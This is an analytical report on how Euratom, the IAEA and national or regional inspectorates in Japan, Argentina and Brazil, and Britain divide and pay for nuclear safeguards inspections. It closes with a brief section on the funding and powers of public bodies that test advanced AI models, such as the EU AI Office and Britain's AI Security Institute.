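The NPA divided the inspections that Euratom and the IAEA both needed, but it did not settle how much Euratom should inspect for its own purposes. Most of Euratom's effort went to Sellafield and La Hague, where the IAEA did much less, but governments and operators had reason to ask whether Euratom's other inspections were necessary, particularly once the IAEA began to cut its routine checks.

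### How much Euratom should inspect

In June 2001 the Commission asked three experts, Christopherson, Eliat and Pellaud, to review the mission and resources of its inspectorate, then called the Euratom Safeguards Office. Pellaud had been a senior safeguards official at the IAEA. The Energy Commissioner received their report, the European Commission's *Review of the Euratom Safeguards Office by a High Level Expert Group* (2002), in February 2002.

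The experts thought the office's first task was to ensure that everyone handling nuclear material kept correct accounts and had effective controls. Their dozen recommendations included more openness and a thorough reform of working methods. They also wanted the office to base its objectives on Community law rather than on other verification regimes. This was hard to reconcile with the NPA, because Euratom and the IAEA planned their joint inspections around the IAEA's criteria. An inspectorate that bases its objectives only on its own law may repeat less of its partner's work, but it may also produce fewer results that the partner can use.

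The Commission adopted the experts' mission statement on 26 June 2002. The European Commission's *Euratoms sikkerhedskontrols virksomhed i 2002* (2003) explains that the Commission also ended the office's separate status and split the work between two directorates in its energy and transport department. A new advisory group of three, again including Pellaud, was to help rethink the inspection methods.

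Until then Euratom had relied almost entirely on its own checks. Under the new mission, inspectors would also judge how well an operator measured and monitored its material, and take this into account when deciding what safeguards the plant needed. For example, instead of reweighing 50 drums, an inspector might trace a few entries in the accounts back to the original weighing records, and check when staff last calibrated the scale and who could alter the figures. In December 2002 the Commission told a seminar of 110 people from nuclear plants and national authorities that such audits, together with risk analysis, would help avoid unnecessary inspections.

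The THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield had recently shown why an operator's methods matter. Its data indicated a significant shortage of material, but in June 2001 the operator's samples were found to be biased, and later tests traced the apparent shortage to systematic errors. A close look at the sampling might have caught the problem sooner. But Euratom's own laboratory at the site helped with the investigation, so the case also supports keeping Euratom's ability to take its own measurements.

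Another drawback of audits is that the IAEA would have to do, and pay for, more work. In the earlier example of 100 containers, Euratom measured 11 and the IAEA measured 15, including five rechecks. If Euratom audited the operator's books instead of measuring anything, the IAEA would have to measure 21 containers, or 40 per cent more, to have the same chance of catching a falsified one.

The European Parliament's industry committee tended to disagree with the Commission. A month before the June decision, it approved a call for a larger safeguards budget by 38 votes to none, with three abstentions. According to Rübig, who drafted the text, people generally considered the office's staff adequate for its tasks before enlargement. The committee also wanted better explanations of discrepancies in the accounts and smaller margins of error in the figures for unaccounted material. Smaller margins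 usually require more or better measurements, which audits alone would not provide.

Euratom's inspection effort fell anyway, to 7,288 person-days in 2002, about 5 per cent fewer than in 2001, while the plutonium under its safeguards grew by 11 tonnes to 569 tonnes. The European Commission attributed the fall to setting priorities. At La Hague, for instance, inspectors stopped routinely verifying the uranium leaving the plant and concentrated on the plutonium. Some of the effort saved went to newly opened plants.

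Member states took much longer to agree on the new methods. The Commission adopted the principles of a new approach on 30 April 2004, and the Council, where the member states' governments meet, began discussing it regularly in October. The European Commission's *Summary of the activities carried out during 2004 and 2005* (2006) lists separate talks in 2005 with Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Britain. It also mentions meetings with large operators about audits and how often inspectors would visit. It does not give each government's position, but says the talks were meant to produce a common understanding that respected everyone's role under the treaty. This suggests that some governments thought the Commission had gone ahead without them.

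Britain, which held the Council presidency, then drafted a paper on a "new framework" for Euratom safeguards. National experts agreed to it on 14 December 2005, according to Times Higher Education's *Outcome of Working Party on Atomic Questions' 14 December proceedings* (2006). A week later, the full Council merely "took note" of it at a meeting on agriculture and fisheries. The Commission turned the paper's principles into a working document, *Implementing Euratom Treaty Safeguards*, and finished it in 2007 with the national experts' consent, five years after the original decision. The document is restricted, so outsiders could not see what the two sides had agreed.

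The IAEA had a smaller part in this. The 2002 mission statement called for redefining cooperation with the IAEA to avoid overlap, but the Commission decided to finish a general draft of its own concept before reconsidering that cooperation. In 2006, after more than a year of consulting governments, the Commission wrote that it had "kept informed" the IAEA and that a framework for future cooperation was under development. This was late for the IAEA, which would have to make up for any measurements Euratom dropped.

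The reform did not save inspection time at first. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission (DG TREN) activities carried out during 2006* (2007), effort rose slightly in 2006 because of new activities such as audits. This was to be expected, because an inspectorate cannot safely drop measurements before it has audited the system it means to rely on. But the EU therefore had to pay for the new method from its budget before benefiting from it.

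Member states could also obstruct inspectors more directly. The Belgian authorities refused an export licence for plutonium samples from the Belgonucléaire MOX plant in Dessel, which Euratom and the IAEA inspected under the NPA. Euratom normally sent these samples to the Commission's research institute in Karlsruhe, Germany, for analysis. Without the licence, it could not chemically analyse the plant's plutonium from March 2001 until at least the end of 2002. If two inspectorates share one laboratory to save money, a single refusal like this can leave both without results.

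### Who reports under the Additional Protocol

After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA drew up a model Additional Protocol to help it find undeclared nuclear work. The EU states and Euratom signed their versions in 1998. Eleven of the 15 member states had completed the formalities by the end of 2002, and the protocols took effect for all 15 on 30 April 2004. This brought the number of countries with such a protocol in force to 58, according to the IAEA.

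The protocol gives the IAEA an expanded declaration of each country's nuclear activities, and the right to visit related places at short notice, which it calls complementary access. The expanded declaration includes things that are not nuclear material at all, such as research projects, the manufacture of certain equipment and plans for future plants. Euratom's inspectors have authority over material, so the governments had to decide who would report the rest. They did not all choose the same answer:

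| Member states in 2004 | Information on nuclear material | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Ten states without nuclear weapons, including Germany and Spain | The Commission reports it | The Commission collects and sends it, but the state answers for its accuracy |
| Austria, Finland and Sweden | The Commission reports it | The state reports directly and sends the Commission a copy |
| France and Britain | The Commission reports it | The state reports directly |

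The IAEA still receives everything from the ten states through one channel, the Commission, but the information goes through an extra step first. If a German company makes centrifuge parts, the Commission sends the details to the IAEA, and the German government remains responsible for any errors. The Commission pays to compile the declarations but is not answerable for most of their contents. It met all its deadlines in the first two years, although many declarations reached it late.

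Austria, Finland and Sweden kept more control and more of the work. The IAEA has to combine two sets of information for each country, one from Luxembourg and one from the national capital. This was less of a burden for Finland and Sweden than it might have been elsewhere, because both already had national safeguards authorities.

EU law does not require a country to have such an authority. Södersten, who interviewed officials in four countries for the Swedish regulator, found that the choice depended on tradition, timing and geopolitics. She considers the result "not optimal", because EU law is meant to even out national differences and operators may now face unequal conditions. The differences are easier to defend from a taxpayer's point of view, because only governments that want a third layer of oversight have to pay for it.

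Ten more countries joined the EU on 1 May 2004, the day after the protocols took effect. Commission inspectors began work there immediately, but the countries still had their own safeguards agreements with the IAEA. In December 2005, Estonia and Slovakia completed the procedures to join the 1973 agreement. In 2006, the Commission sent formal letters to five countries that had not. Until a country joined, both inspectorates covered its plants, presumably without the 1973 Protocol's rules for dividing the work. Most of these plants were power reactors and stores, which need little inspection, so the extra cost was probably small.

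### Fewer routine checks by the IAEA

The Additional Protocol added to the IAEA's work at first, but the wider information it provides also allowed the IAEA to reduce routine checks under what are known as integrated safeguards. To make a bomb from spent fuel, a state needs a plant to extract the plutonium. If the IAEA is confident that no hidden plant exists, it can allow more time to detect missing spent fuel, lengthening the detection goal at power reactors from three months to a year.

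This removes the reason for quarterly inspections. Safeguards specialists estimated in 2004 that integrated safeguards would save about 5 per cent of the IAEA's person-days overall, and about 20 per cent at reactors and LEU fuel plants. The largest plutonium plants benefit less because their material is much closer to being usable in a weapon.

The IAEA had brought these checks to the EU by early 2010, but Euratom's treaty duties did not change, and this unsettled the division of work under the NPA. In 1995, the 40 ordinary reactors had 120 interim inspections a year, and an equal split gave each body 60. If the IAEA decided that it no longer needed any of these inspections, Euratom could take on all 120, which would double its trips and save nothing overall. It could also continue with 60, or decide that it too needed fewer.

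Article 77 does not specify how many visits Euratom must make, so a critic can accept that the treaty is binding and still argue that the Commission inspects too much.

### Whether Euratom's extra effort is redundant

The case against Euratom's more frequent visits is that they seem to guard against very little if the IAEA, which has the more serious suspicion to rule out, is satisfied with one yearly check and an occasional surprise visit at a German reactor. Operators still have to escort the Euratom inspectors, and EU taxpayers still pay for them. The reform saves the IAEA money but may not save the EU any.

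Defenders of Euratom reply that it has a different job, which includes catching operators' errors and negligence. In 2002, for example, the annual inventory check at Cadarache in southern France found an unacceptable discrepancy in the plutonium accounts. The operator began remeasuring material and revising its accounting procedures, and the Commission followed up. Because France already has nuclear weapons, a discrepancy there is of little use for detecting whether a new country is acquiring them, but it still matters for keeping track of the plutonium.

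Euratom also has to keep the Community's promises to foreign suppliers. Nuclear cooperation agreements with countries outside the EU can attach conditions to material, such as requiring the supplier's consent before re-export. Operators must record which conditions apply to which material, and the Commission must ensure that operators comply. An IAEA finding that all of Germany's material remains in peaceful use does not show whether a particular batch was re-exported without the supplier's consent.

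These replies justify Euratom's existence better than they justify any particular number of visits. Keeping track of suppliers' conditions is mostly bookkeeping, which the Commission can do from Luxembourg. Cadarache is a reason to inspect plutonium plants in France, where the IAEA visits only the plants it selects, but not to inspect a Spanish reactor four times a year. The argument that inspections are redundant is strongest for ordinary reactors and LEU fuel plants in countries under integrated safeguards, where both bodies check the same countable items and neither expects that the material could quickly be made into a weapon.

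Even at reactors, ending Euratom's visits could save less effort than it appears to. The IAEA takes Euratom's inspections into account when it plans its own, so if Euratom stopped going, the IAEA might reasonably want to go more often. Some of Euratom's seemingly redundant effort may be what allows the IAEA to make so few visits. It is hard to say how much, because nobody seems to have published figures for the two agencies' effort at individual plants since 2010.

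### An attempt to measure the savings

A regression analysis from 2024 tried to work out whether three innovations, including integrated safeguards, had reduced the IAEA's inspection effort. Regression estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other listed factors constant. The analysis used the IAEA's worldwide total of person-days for each year from 1980 to 2022, taken from its annual reports and safeguards statements. The full model has eight explanatory variables:

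- the amount of nuclear material under safeguards
- the number of facilities
- the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants
- the number of Additional Protocols in force
- the number of states under integrated safeguards
- the number of instruments sending data to the IAEA remotely
- voluntary contributions from governments
- the year

In the full model, each additional state under integrated safeguards is associated with 176 fewer person-days a year. The figure is 178 when the number of facilities is left out, and both results are highly statistically significant. Each additional protocol is associated with an increase of similar size, so the two changes roughly cancel out for a state that first accepts a protocol and later moves to integrated safeguards. Voluntary contributions have no detectable effect.

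Each extra remote data stream is associated with about 2.5 more person-days, even though remote data transfer is meant to reduce visits and the IAEA estimated that it saved about 277 person-days in 2010. A likely explanation is that the IAEA installed more instruments while its workload was growing for other reasons. Most of the variables rose over the same decades, and their effects are difficult to separate with at most 43 yearly observations.

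The results also depend on the measure of effort. When effort is measured in inspections rather than person-days, integrated safeguards has no significant effect in the models that include drivers of workload, such as the number of facilities. The effect is significant only in the model without those drivers, where each state under integrated safeguards is associated with about ten fewer inspections a year, but that model explains little of the variation from year to year.

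The figure of 176 person-days cannot be right as a saving per country in Europe. Ten Euratom states without nuclear weapons belonged to the 1973 agreement at the end of 1994. Saving 176 person-days in each would total 1,760, but by early 1995 the IAEA was spending only about 1,200 person-days a year at all their plants. Several of the ten, such as Luxembourg and Ireland, had no power reactors. A country with many plants could save far more than 176 person-days, but most countries would save much less.

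The analysis also counts only IAEA inspectors. If Euratom took over an inspection from the IAEA, the model would show a saving even though the total work stayed the same. The analysis supports the view that integrated safeguards reduce the IAEA's effort, as one would expect from the change in detection goals. But it cannot show whether the two inspectorates together spend less in Europe. That would require figures for each country and for Euratom.

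### Short-notice inspections with two inspectorates

Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA replaces some scheduled inspections with random ones at short notice. This can deter diversion with fewer visits, because operators cannot plan around inspections they cannot predict. The approach works well for one inspectorate, but when two are involved it undoes some of the advantages of joint planning.

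The Additional Protocol normally requires at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access. When inspectors are already at a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. The state may send people to accompany them, provided this does not delay the IAEA. The IAEA first used complementary access in the EU on 21 December 2004, in Helsinki, with a Commission inspector present. In 2005 it carried out further visits in almost all the states under the 1973 agreement.

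The European Commission describes the rules on access as complex, and it instructs its officials on such visits to make sure that everyone respects the rights of the IAEA, the member state and the operator. Its inspector therefore has a different task from the IAEA's, and one inspector could not do both. The "one job, one person" principle does not help much here because it was designed for measurements that either inspector could make.

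Keeping inspectors available for random inspections is a bigger expense than travel. Suppose the IAEA visits one in five of 40 reactors at random each year. That makes eight visits, or 16 trips if both the IAEA and the Commission attend each one. The old quarterly scheme took 120 trips even when only one inspector went each time. If the Commission keeps one inspector on call every working day, it has about 220 days of standby for eight visits. The inspector can do desk work in the meantime, but cannot join a long inspection at La Hague.

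It is also harder to surprise an operator when more people know about a visit. The IAEA has to alert Euratom's office in Luxembourg early enough for an inspector to travel, and in Finland or Sweden a national official may want to attend as well. Waiting for them gives the operator more time to prepare, but they may miss the start if the IAEA goes ahead without them. Stationing inspectors near the larger plants would reduce this problem, but it would be expensive to do the same for a reactor that is expected to be visited once every five years.

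### The 2025 regulation

Euratom's rules for operators date from 2005. The Commission completed an evaluation of them, SWD(2023) 5, in 2022, after hearing from 85 operators and 23 national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), the evaluation found that the rules had worked well but gradually became less effective as the industry and its technology changed. The recommended improvements include lighter reporting for less sensitive material and better rules for closing plants and burying waste. None of them would change how Euratom and the IAEA divide inspections.

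The Commission proposed a new regulation in December 2023, and the governments examined it in meetings over the next six months. Pacheco (2024), in *Member states beef up safety rules amid growing nuclear power market*, reported that the discussions were mainly about the level of inspections, the Commission's role as a watchdog and keeping material in civil use. One diplomat thought the rules "too cumbersome for operators to implement". Another said that no country opposed the rules, but that several wanted to monitor how the Commission used its inspection powers, to be sure that its assessments were thorough. Governments had similar worries about the burden and quality of Euratom's supervision 20 years earlier.

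The Council of the European Union reached political agreement on 24 June 2024, according to its *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2025), and formally approved the regulation in February 2025. The regulation entered into force on 6 July 2025, although some of its reporting formats apply only later.

Pacheco expected more inspections as a result, but the regulation mainly covers what operators must report. Users of small amounts of nuclear material face lighter requirements, and reports must be electronic. Operators of certain complex installations must involve the Commission at the design stage, an approach called safeguards by design. Involving it early could make it cheaper for Euratom and the IAEA to share instruments. The European Commission (2025) also mentions new templates for underground waste repositories and novel reactors.

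The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) is more cautious than the proposal in at least one respect. It leaves out some items other than nuclear material that the Commission had wanted to cover where cooperation agreements with foreign suppliers applied to them. Its preamble also says that inspections should be confined to the objectives of the treaty's safeguards chapter. A government or an operator can cite this if inspectors take on other tasks, though it does not reduce the number of visits.

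The proposal kept the cost to the EU within the existing safeguards budget. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment, citing the earlier evaluation, the sensitivity of the information and the technical nature of the rules. Operators have therefore been promised a lighter burden without an official forecast of how much they will save. The regulation calls for an evaluation within ten years, which may be the first chance to measure the savings.

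### Cooperation since the new rules

The EU publicly supports the reform that reduced the IAEA's routine checks. A statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), backs integrated safeguards as a way to make safeguards more effective and efficient. It says the IAEA has reached its broader conclusion about peaceful use for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others.

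The arrangements for individual plants are less settled. Each plant under IAEA safeguards should have a "facility attachment", a detailed document that records the agreed inspection effort there. In a joint statement with the Commission in January 2025, the Council of the European Union noted that up-to-date attachments were important to the Commission when it set its own rules for a plant. The Commission promised to keep working with the IAEA "with the aim to agree" on current versions where needed.

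The statement does not say how many attachments are out of date or which side is responsible for the delay. The delay is a mild sign of strain, and might only reflect a shortage of staff for a tedious job. But if a plant has changed its process or installed automatic instruments since the two bodies last agreed on its attachment, the estimate of effort may include work that is no longer needed, or leave too little time for work that has become necessary. An operator may also have to follow Euratom rules that the Commission cannot easily update until the IAEA has agreed to its part.

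## How Japan, Argentina and Brazil, and Britain divide the same work

Some of the friction between Euratom and the IAEA comes from Euratom's own history, and some would arise wherever two inspectorates cover the same plants. Comparing Japan, Argentina and Brazil, and Britain helps to distinguish these causes, because the IAEA works with a different kind of partner in each case.

Article 15 of the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977* (1978) requires Japan and the IAEA to each bear their own expenses, with the same exceptions as in Europe. Argentina, Brazil and Britain have essentially the same terms, because the IAEA negotiates from a model text. The arrangements differ in who runs the second inspectorate and how much of the work it does.

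### Japan's bid for equal treatment

In 1958 American officials worried that Japan would ask for whatever privileges Euratom received. Japan did ask, and in 1977 it largely got them. Article 2 of the Protocol, reproduced in the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, promises Japan treatment "not less favourable" than the IAEA gives to other states "or a group of States". The Protocol does not name Euratom, but Euratom was the only obvious candidate for such a group.

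The promise applies only if Japan's national system is as functionally independent and technically effective as the systems it wants to be compared with. Japan therefore had to pay for its own serious inspectorate before it could expect the IAEA to ease its inspections of Japanese plants. Independence is also harder for Japan to show than for Euratom, because Japan's inspectors work for the government whose commitments the IAEA is checking.

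Most of the other terms, including the agreed ceilings on inspection effort, follow the Euratom agreement closely. IAEA inspectors rely on watching Japanese inspectors where that is enough, but the IAEA must still make some measurements of its own.

Euratom and the IAEA gave up the observation regime in 1992, but Japan and the IAEA still inspect together. The Nuclear Material Control Centre (NMCC), a foundation that does most of the inspecting on the government's behalf, sends its inspectors into plants at the same time as the IAEA's. According to NMCC, the two teams share radiation detectors, cameras and seals.

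Japan spent 1,954 person-days on these inspections in 2025, including time accompanying the IAEA. NMCC accounted for 1,810 of them and the Nuclear Regulation Authority's own staff for 144, according to the regulator's yearly summary, *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2026).

| Type of site | Sites inspected | Japanese person-days, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants | 3 | 717 |
| Research centres and other licensed users | 44 | 608 |
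| Enrichment and fuel plants | 6 | 336 |
| Power reactors | 55 | 183 |
| Research reactors | 15 | 80 |
| Other | 4 | 30 |

The reprocessing plants took more than a third of the inspection days, although none was in normal operation. The large plant at Rokkasho was unfinished, and the Tokai plant was being decommissioned. Power reactors held over five times as much plutonium, nearly all of it in fuel, but took a quarter as many days. Per tonne of plutonium, Japan put about 22 times as much effort into inspecting the reprocessing plants as the reactors. The reprocessing sites at Sellafield and La Hague also dominated Euratom's workload, so the difference seems to come from the material rather than the institutions.

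Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority told operators in *保障措置実施に係る事業者連絡会* (2026) that the IAEA spends more than 20 per cent of its worldwide inspection person-days in Japan. If the worldwide total is still near its 1993 level of 8,153, the IAEA spends at least 1,600 person-days a year there, not far below Japan's own figure. This is only a rough guess, but it is consistent with both bodies sending people to the same visits.

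Japan is still costly to inspect, even though the IAEA has concluded every year since 2003 that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. IAEA members pay according to their means, so other countries cover most of the IAEA's bill for inspecting plants that Japan chose to build.

Japan's own bill is rising too. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *令和９年度原子力規制委員会主要事業説明資料集* requests ¥5.30 billion for safeguards in fiscal 2027, up 52 per cent from the fiscal 2026 budget of ¥3.49 billion. This includes money for NMCC's inspections and its processing of operators' reports. NMCC had 172 staff in early 2025, or fewer than 11 inspection days per staff member that year. Many of them analyse samples or keep accounts, so here too person-days measure only part of the cost.

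The government expects its inspectors to be overstretched once Rokkasho is fully operating. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's interim review, *国内保障措置制度のあり方に関する検討状況（中間報告）* (2026), proposes giving NMCC powers that only the regulator's inspectors now have. These cover visits to check a plant's design and the IAEA's short-notice visits, when someone has to get the operator to respond on the spot to any unexpected IAEA requests. The review also proposes merging NMCC's inspection and data-processing roles, which have separate budgets. Some participants thought Japan should first decide how much of the work it wants to take on relative to the IAEA.

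Since 2020 Japan's regulator has inspected some small users of nuclear material without the IAEA, and it reports the results to the agency. In 2025 it spent 22 person-days at 13 of them. These inspections cost the IAEA nothing and cover places that international inspectors would have little reason to visit often.

### Shared instruments at Rokkasho

When Japan and the IAEA began discussing safeguards for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 1988, they had no model for a plant of that size. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes a multinational forum that worked on the problem until 1992. Japan, the IAEA and the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, also studied whether inspectors could use an authenticated copy of the signals from the operator's instruments.

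The two inspectorates also share a laboratory at the plant, which they have run jointly since 2005, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority. An on-site laboratory avoids the problem Euratom had when Belgium refused an export licence for plutonium samples, but it makes the IAEA dependent on a building in the country it is inspecting.

The same operator is building J-MOX next to the reprocessing plant. The factory is designed to make up to 130 tonnes of MOX fuel a year. If the fuel averaged 6 per cent plutonium, that output would contain 7,800 kg of plutonium, and the usual formula would allow the IAEA 30 × √7,800, or about 2,650 person-days of inspection a year. That is more than Japan used for all its inspections in 2025. The plant is highly automated, which leaves inspectors few chances to handle the material, so the plan is to use more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more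 than 50 cameras, which will send data to a central server.

*J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes how the IAEA, the Japanese regulator and the operator divide this equipment so that each instrument has one owner, which maintains it. The three parties also split the development work, and each hires its own contractors. This applies the own-expenses rule to one machine at a time, so they don't have to negotiate a percentage for every detector. Common designs for components and software keep down the cost of connecting and maintaining the systems.

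Owning the equipment does not give the operator control over how the IAEA uses the data. The IAEA takes part in every step for shared equipment, from specification to maintenance, and a joint technical committee has to approve each stage before the next begins. One of the operator's systems will measure plutonium left inside the sealed glove boxes where machines process the powder. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States is developing it under contract to the operator. Before the IAEA can rely on this system, the agency has to work out how to split the signal securely and authenticate its own copy. The IAEA has to pay for whatever is needed to make the readings trustworthy, even though the operator pays for the detector.

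Delays are expensive under this arrangement, and the body that pays for them may have had no part in causing them. Construction of J-MOX began in 2010, stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and restarted in September 2022. The IAEA had based its budget on a 2012 opening, so it had to allow for a decade of inflation. Further delays would mean keeping project staff for longer, and instruments already delivered could age in storage while their software went out of date. Surveillance cameras are less of a concern because the IAEA can use them elsewhere. The Japanese regulator's plans for fiscal 2027 still included installing instruments, and it requested ¥1.57 billion for J-MOX equipment, up from ¥0.18 billion the year before.

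Governments also help the IAEA in kind. The United States, France, Japan and the European Commission have supplied experts or tested equipment, which lets the IAEA spend more of its budget on building the systems. One such expert, who joined in January 2024 at no cost to the IAEA, had previously worked on J-MOX for the operator. Chew and colleagues, who include staff of the operator and the regulator, value him as a bridge between the two sides. He probably saves time, but the arrangement is uncomfortable for an agency whose equipment rules require it to treat partners as potential adversaries.

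### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were rivals when they began joint inspections. Both had developed sensitive nuclear technology outside full IAEA safeguards, and neither belonged to the NPT in 1991. In July of that year they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro. In December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which took effect in March 1994.

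ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The inspectors usually work for nuclear institutions in their own countries, but answer to ABACC while on its missions. At Brazil's uranium enrichment plant in Resende, the ABACC inspector is Argentine, and the IAEA also sends an inspector. Operators report to their national authority, which reports to ABACC, which reports to the IAEA.

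Borrowing inspectors lets ABACC manage with a small permanent staff. It also makes the agency look cheaper than it is, because the institutions that lend the inspectors have to do without them while they are away.

ABACC's cross-inspection answers the charge of self-inspection more directly than Euratom's system does. The Commission might send a German inspector to a German plant, but ABACC always sends inspectors from the neighbouring country, which has the strongest reason to look carefully. A government that obstructs them can also expect the same treatment for its own inspectors. But if the two governments agreed to overlook something, cross-inspection would not expose it, and a third country would have only the IAEA to rely on.

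Argentina and Brazil fund ABACC equally and have equal numbers of seats on the commission that runs it, although Brazil's economy is several times larger. Equal funding suits a body meant to reassure each country about the other, because neither can claim to own it. But if one government pays late, ABACC is short of up to half its income. The IAEA is less exposed to a single late payment, because its largest contributor supplies about a quarter of its income. Equal shares would also be hard to extend to a large group with both very rich and very poor countries.

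The four-party agreement requires the IAEA to reach its own conclusions, but also to coordinate with ABACC so that the two agencies avoid unnecessary duplication and work jointly where feasible. They inspect together and share cameras, seals and measuring instruments. Even with ABACC involved, the IAEA held out for a better view when Brazil hid its centrifuges at Resende behind panels to protect the design. Under a compromise in late 2004, inspectors could see more of the pipework but not the centrifuges themselves.

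ABACC has also developed a sampling method that is useful to inspectors elsewhere. Enrichment plants handle uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive compound that is awkward to ship. The method traps the compound on small alumina pellets and turns it into a more stable solid, which is safer and easier to send to a laboratory. A small agency can therefore reduce another inspectorate's costs without taking over any of its inspections.

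### Britain replaces Euratom

Euratom had applied safeguards at British civil nuclear plants since 1973. When Britain prepared to leave Euratom, it had to replace this regional inspectorate with a national one. The job went to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety.

*BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019) says the change required Britain to have its own computer system for tracking nuclear material, and to run it alongside Euratom's before switching over. ONR had to recruit and train inspectors. The government had to negotiate a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA and cooperation agreements with other countries. Britain was also to take ownership of Euratom's safeguards equipment in the country and pay the EU an amount based on its value.

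Very little of this depends on how many plants a country has. A country with five reactors needs the software, the legal agreements and a core of trained staff, just as one with 50 does. Euratom spreads these fixed costs across all its members, and a country that leaves has to pay them all itself. Britain also had to start paying for its own system while Euratom was still doing the job, because a gap between the two would have left nobody keeping account of its nuclear material.

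Ministers at first planned for a system that would meet the IAEA's requirements on the day Britain left and reach Euratom's standard later. But the draft withdrawal agreement of November 2018 called for "equivalent effectiveness and coverage" to Euratom's. A transition period then kept Euratom in place until the end of 2020, which gave ONR 21 months longer to prepare than the original leaving date would have.

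The change also raised the question of who should pay. The EU budget funds Euratom's inspectors, but fees regulations made in 2021 let ONR recover safeguards costs from the operators it regulates. A national body can do this fairly easily because it already charges the same companies for safety regulation. Operators then have a direct interest in keeping the inspectorate's costs down, which could be good or bad.

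The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* shows that ONR carried out 20 on-site inspections and 11 assessments of documents submitted by operators in 2025. It was satisfied with 18 of the inspections and asked for improvements after the other two. It also processed more than a thousand accounting reports, containing about half a million lines of data, and sent them to the IAEA. The IAEA carried out 31 inspections at four designated facilities on two sites.

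Euratom spent just over 3,000 person-days in Britain in 1996. ONR counts inspections rather than days, but even if each of its 20 inspections had taken ten person-days, the total would be only 200. The difference is partly because Sellafield no longer reprocesses fuel. ONR's inspectors also do a different job, mainly checking whether an operator's records, measurement systems and procedures are sound, much as the Commission proposed for Euratom in 2002. ONR sometimes combines these visits with safety and security inspections, which Euratom's inspectors could not do. Matching Euratom's effectiveness evidently did not require as much inspection, although the number of visits alone is not enough to tell whether Britain matched it.

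The IAEA relies on ONR more for accounts and access than for measurements. ONR consults operators before IAEA inspections, oversees the preparations and sends someone along where necessary. There is no sign that the two divide measurements as Euratom and the IAEA do. The accounts have caused some extra work because British rules require a different format from the agreement with the IAEA. Discrepancies appear when ONR converts the reports, and it has to help the IAEA understand them.

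Britain's departure from Euratom is good evidence that replacing a regional body brings fixed costs, but it probably understates what the IAEA would have to spend if, say, Spain left. Britain is a nuclear-weapon state with a voluntary-offer agreement, so the IAEA inspected only four facilities there in 2025, although Britain had 67 separate accounting areas and more than 130 small users of nuclear material, such as universities. Britain can also withdraw material from safeguards, and reports each year on what it has withdrawn. In Spain the IAEA would have to verify all peaceful nuclear material. It could no longer use Euratom's measurements at any plant, so it would have to do more itself or trust a new, untested national body.

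### The four arrangements compared

Euratom's most distinctive feature is that its inspectors can do a job alone and the IAEA will use the result, subject to checks. Japan has capable inspectors and plenty of shared equipment, but its Protocol only lets the IAEA observe them. The most likely reason is that Japanese inspectors work for the state under inspection, while Euratom's work for an institution that answers to many states. ABACC falls between the two because its inspectors come from outside the inspected country, but from only one other country.

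| Second inspectorate | Who inspects besides the IAEA | Who funds the second inspectorate | How the IAEA uses its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | European Commission staff | EU budget | Uses results of tasks Euratom does alone, with checks |
| Japan's national system | The regulator and NMCC | Japanese government | Inspects alongside it, shares equipment and makes its own measurements |
| ABACC | Argentines in Brazil, Brazilians in Argentina | The two governments, equally | Inspects jointly and shares equipment, but reaches its own conclusions |
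| Britain's ONR | National regulator | Largely operators, through fees | Uses its accounts and help with access; inspects only selected facilities |

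## Splitting the cost of AI verification between national, regional and international bodies

Several public bodies already test advanced AI models, and some test the same models. This is an early form of AI verification, in which an outside body checks that developers or states follow agreed rules. No international body inspects AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear material. The existing bodies each pay for their own work, mainly because governments have not agreed on another arrangement.

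### The bodies that exist in late 2026

The European Commission's AI Office is the closest counterpart to the Euratom inspectorate. The EU budget pays for it, and it deals with companies directly. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose AI models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) adds in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this access can include source code and that the office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

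The AI Office is small for these tasks. Shortly before the powers took effect, it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to a Commission reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units most involved, which cover compliance and the risks of the most advanced models, have 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, which would bring the total to about 110. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

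EU law avoids most double inspection by giving each AI system one supervisor. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, systems that developers build on their own models, and systems built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most of the rest. But the law does not stop a body outside the EU from testing the same model.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within a government department, tests leading models before their release through arrangements with the companies. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

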